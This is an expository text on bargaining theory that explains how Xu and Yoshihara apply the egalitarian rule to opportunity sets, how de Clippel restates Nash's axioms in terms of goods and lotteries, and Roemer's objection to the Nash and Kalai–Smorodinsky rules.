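Xu and Yoshihara cite characterisations of the egalitarian rule by Ginés and Marhuenda and by Chen and Maskin for economies with a fixed number of goods. These results use Pareto efficiency, a weak symmetry axiom and payoff monotonicity, which requires that everyone gain if everyone becomes better at turning goods into utility. They do not use the consistency axiom, but payoff monotonicity follows neither from Roemer's idea of equal resources nor from Dworkin's principles.

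### Equal opportunities instead of equal utilities

*Bargaining Theory Over Opportunity Assignments and the Egalitarian Solution* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2021) applies the egalitarian rule to people's opportunity sets instead of their utilities. A person's opportunity set contains all the combinations of living conditions, such as skills or health, that they could achieve with the goods they receive. The rule selects the best of the assignments of goods in which everyone's opportunity set ranks equally.

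Suppose two pupils share 12 hours of tuition. Each hour allows pupil 1 to advance by two levels and pupil 2 by one, if they work hard. The rule gives pupil 1 four hours and pupil 2 eight, so that both can reach level 8. If pupil 2 prefers to work less and stops at level 3, they are not entitled to more tuition. A rule that equalised utility would also depend on how much each pupil dislikes effort.

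The characterisation uses weak efficiency, a symmetry axiom, contraction independence and a requirement that the rule treat two assignments alike if each person's opportunity set ranks the same in both. Once every opportunity set has a number, the problem becomes an ordinary nonconvex bargaining problem, and the axioms imply the egalitarian rule, as they do when the numbers are utilities.

The comparison between people now depends on a ranking of opportunity sets that everyone shares. Xu and Yoshihara suggest that a society could agree on one through public debate and voting. They also mention that it can be derived from personal rankings by assuming that whoever has a strictly larger set is better off. Under this assumption, everyone must rank sets the same way. Suppose Ann ranks a set C above a set D, but Ben does not. Then there is a set C′ slightly smaller than C, and a set D′ slightly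 larger than D, such that Ann still ranks C′ above D′. Ann with D′ is better off than Ben with D. Ben is at least as well off with D as with C, and Ben with C is better off than Ann with C′. So Ann is better off with D′ than with C′, which contradicts her ranking.

The assumption that everyone ranks opportunity sets the same way is strong. If one person values music more and another values sport more, someone with a larger choice of music may be no better off than someone with a slightly smaller choice. Xu and Yoshihara acknowledge that the theorem can fail if people's rankings differ, because people with identical opportunity sets may then value them differently. Xu and Yoshihara's ranking also values each set by its best element, so someone who can choose among twenty equally good careers has no better opportunities than someone with only one of them.

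### Axioms for goods and lotteries

Another way to restore the missing information is to state the axioms in terms of actual agreements. In de Clippel's model, a problem consists of the bundles of goods that two people could receive and their preferences over lotteries on those bundles. Contraction independence then concerns removing possible agreements, and anonymity concerns people trading places in an actual negotiation.

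These versions of Nash's axioms allow many rules, including a form of leximin based on a reference bundle, such as one dollar. This rule measures every lottery by the number of dollars that the person would find equally good for certain, and applies leximin to these amounts. It requires no comparison of utilities, because it compares amounts of money. It can also give different outcomes for negotiations with identical feasible sets. When two people divide $4 and value every dollar equally, each gets $2. If person 1 instead has utility √m for m dollars and could get up to $16, the feasible set is the same, but both get a lottery that each values at about $2.44. The utility vector (2, 2) would now give person 1 an agreement worth $4 and person 2 one worth $2. With several kinds of goods, the outcome depends on the reference bundle, so the arbitrator has to justify that choice.

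de Clippel excludes this rule with an axiom that the outcome must not depend on people's preferences between alternatives that are not available. In the example, nobody can receive exactly $2.44, so how person 1 ranks that amount must not matter. Together with the other axioms, a requirement that both people gain and one that the rule include all lotteries that both people find equally good, this leaves only the Nash rule. A similar theorem holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but only if there are at least two kinds of goods.

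Together with the other axioms, this axiom implies that each person must win with probability 1/2 when there are only three outcomes: person 1 gets a prize, person 2 gets a different prize, or nobody gets anything. Each person prefers a higher probability of their own prize, so we can't tell from their preferences over the available lotteries how valuable the prizes are.

Roemer regarded this as an objection to the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. If person 1's prize is a silver dollar and person 2's is a Rolls-Royce, he expects people to agree to make the dollar much more likely than the car. De Clippel would let the other person have the car, but notes that this reflects altruism, which the model excludes. If dollars measure utility and the car is worth $200,000, the egalitarian rule also makes the dollar more likely, but it gives person 2 the car only about once in 200,000 lotteries.
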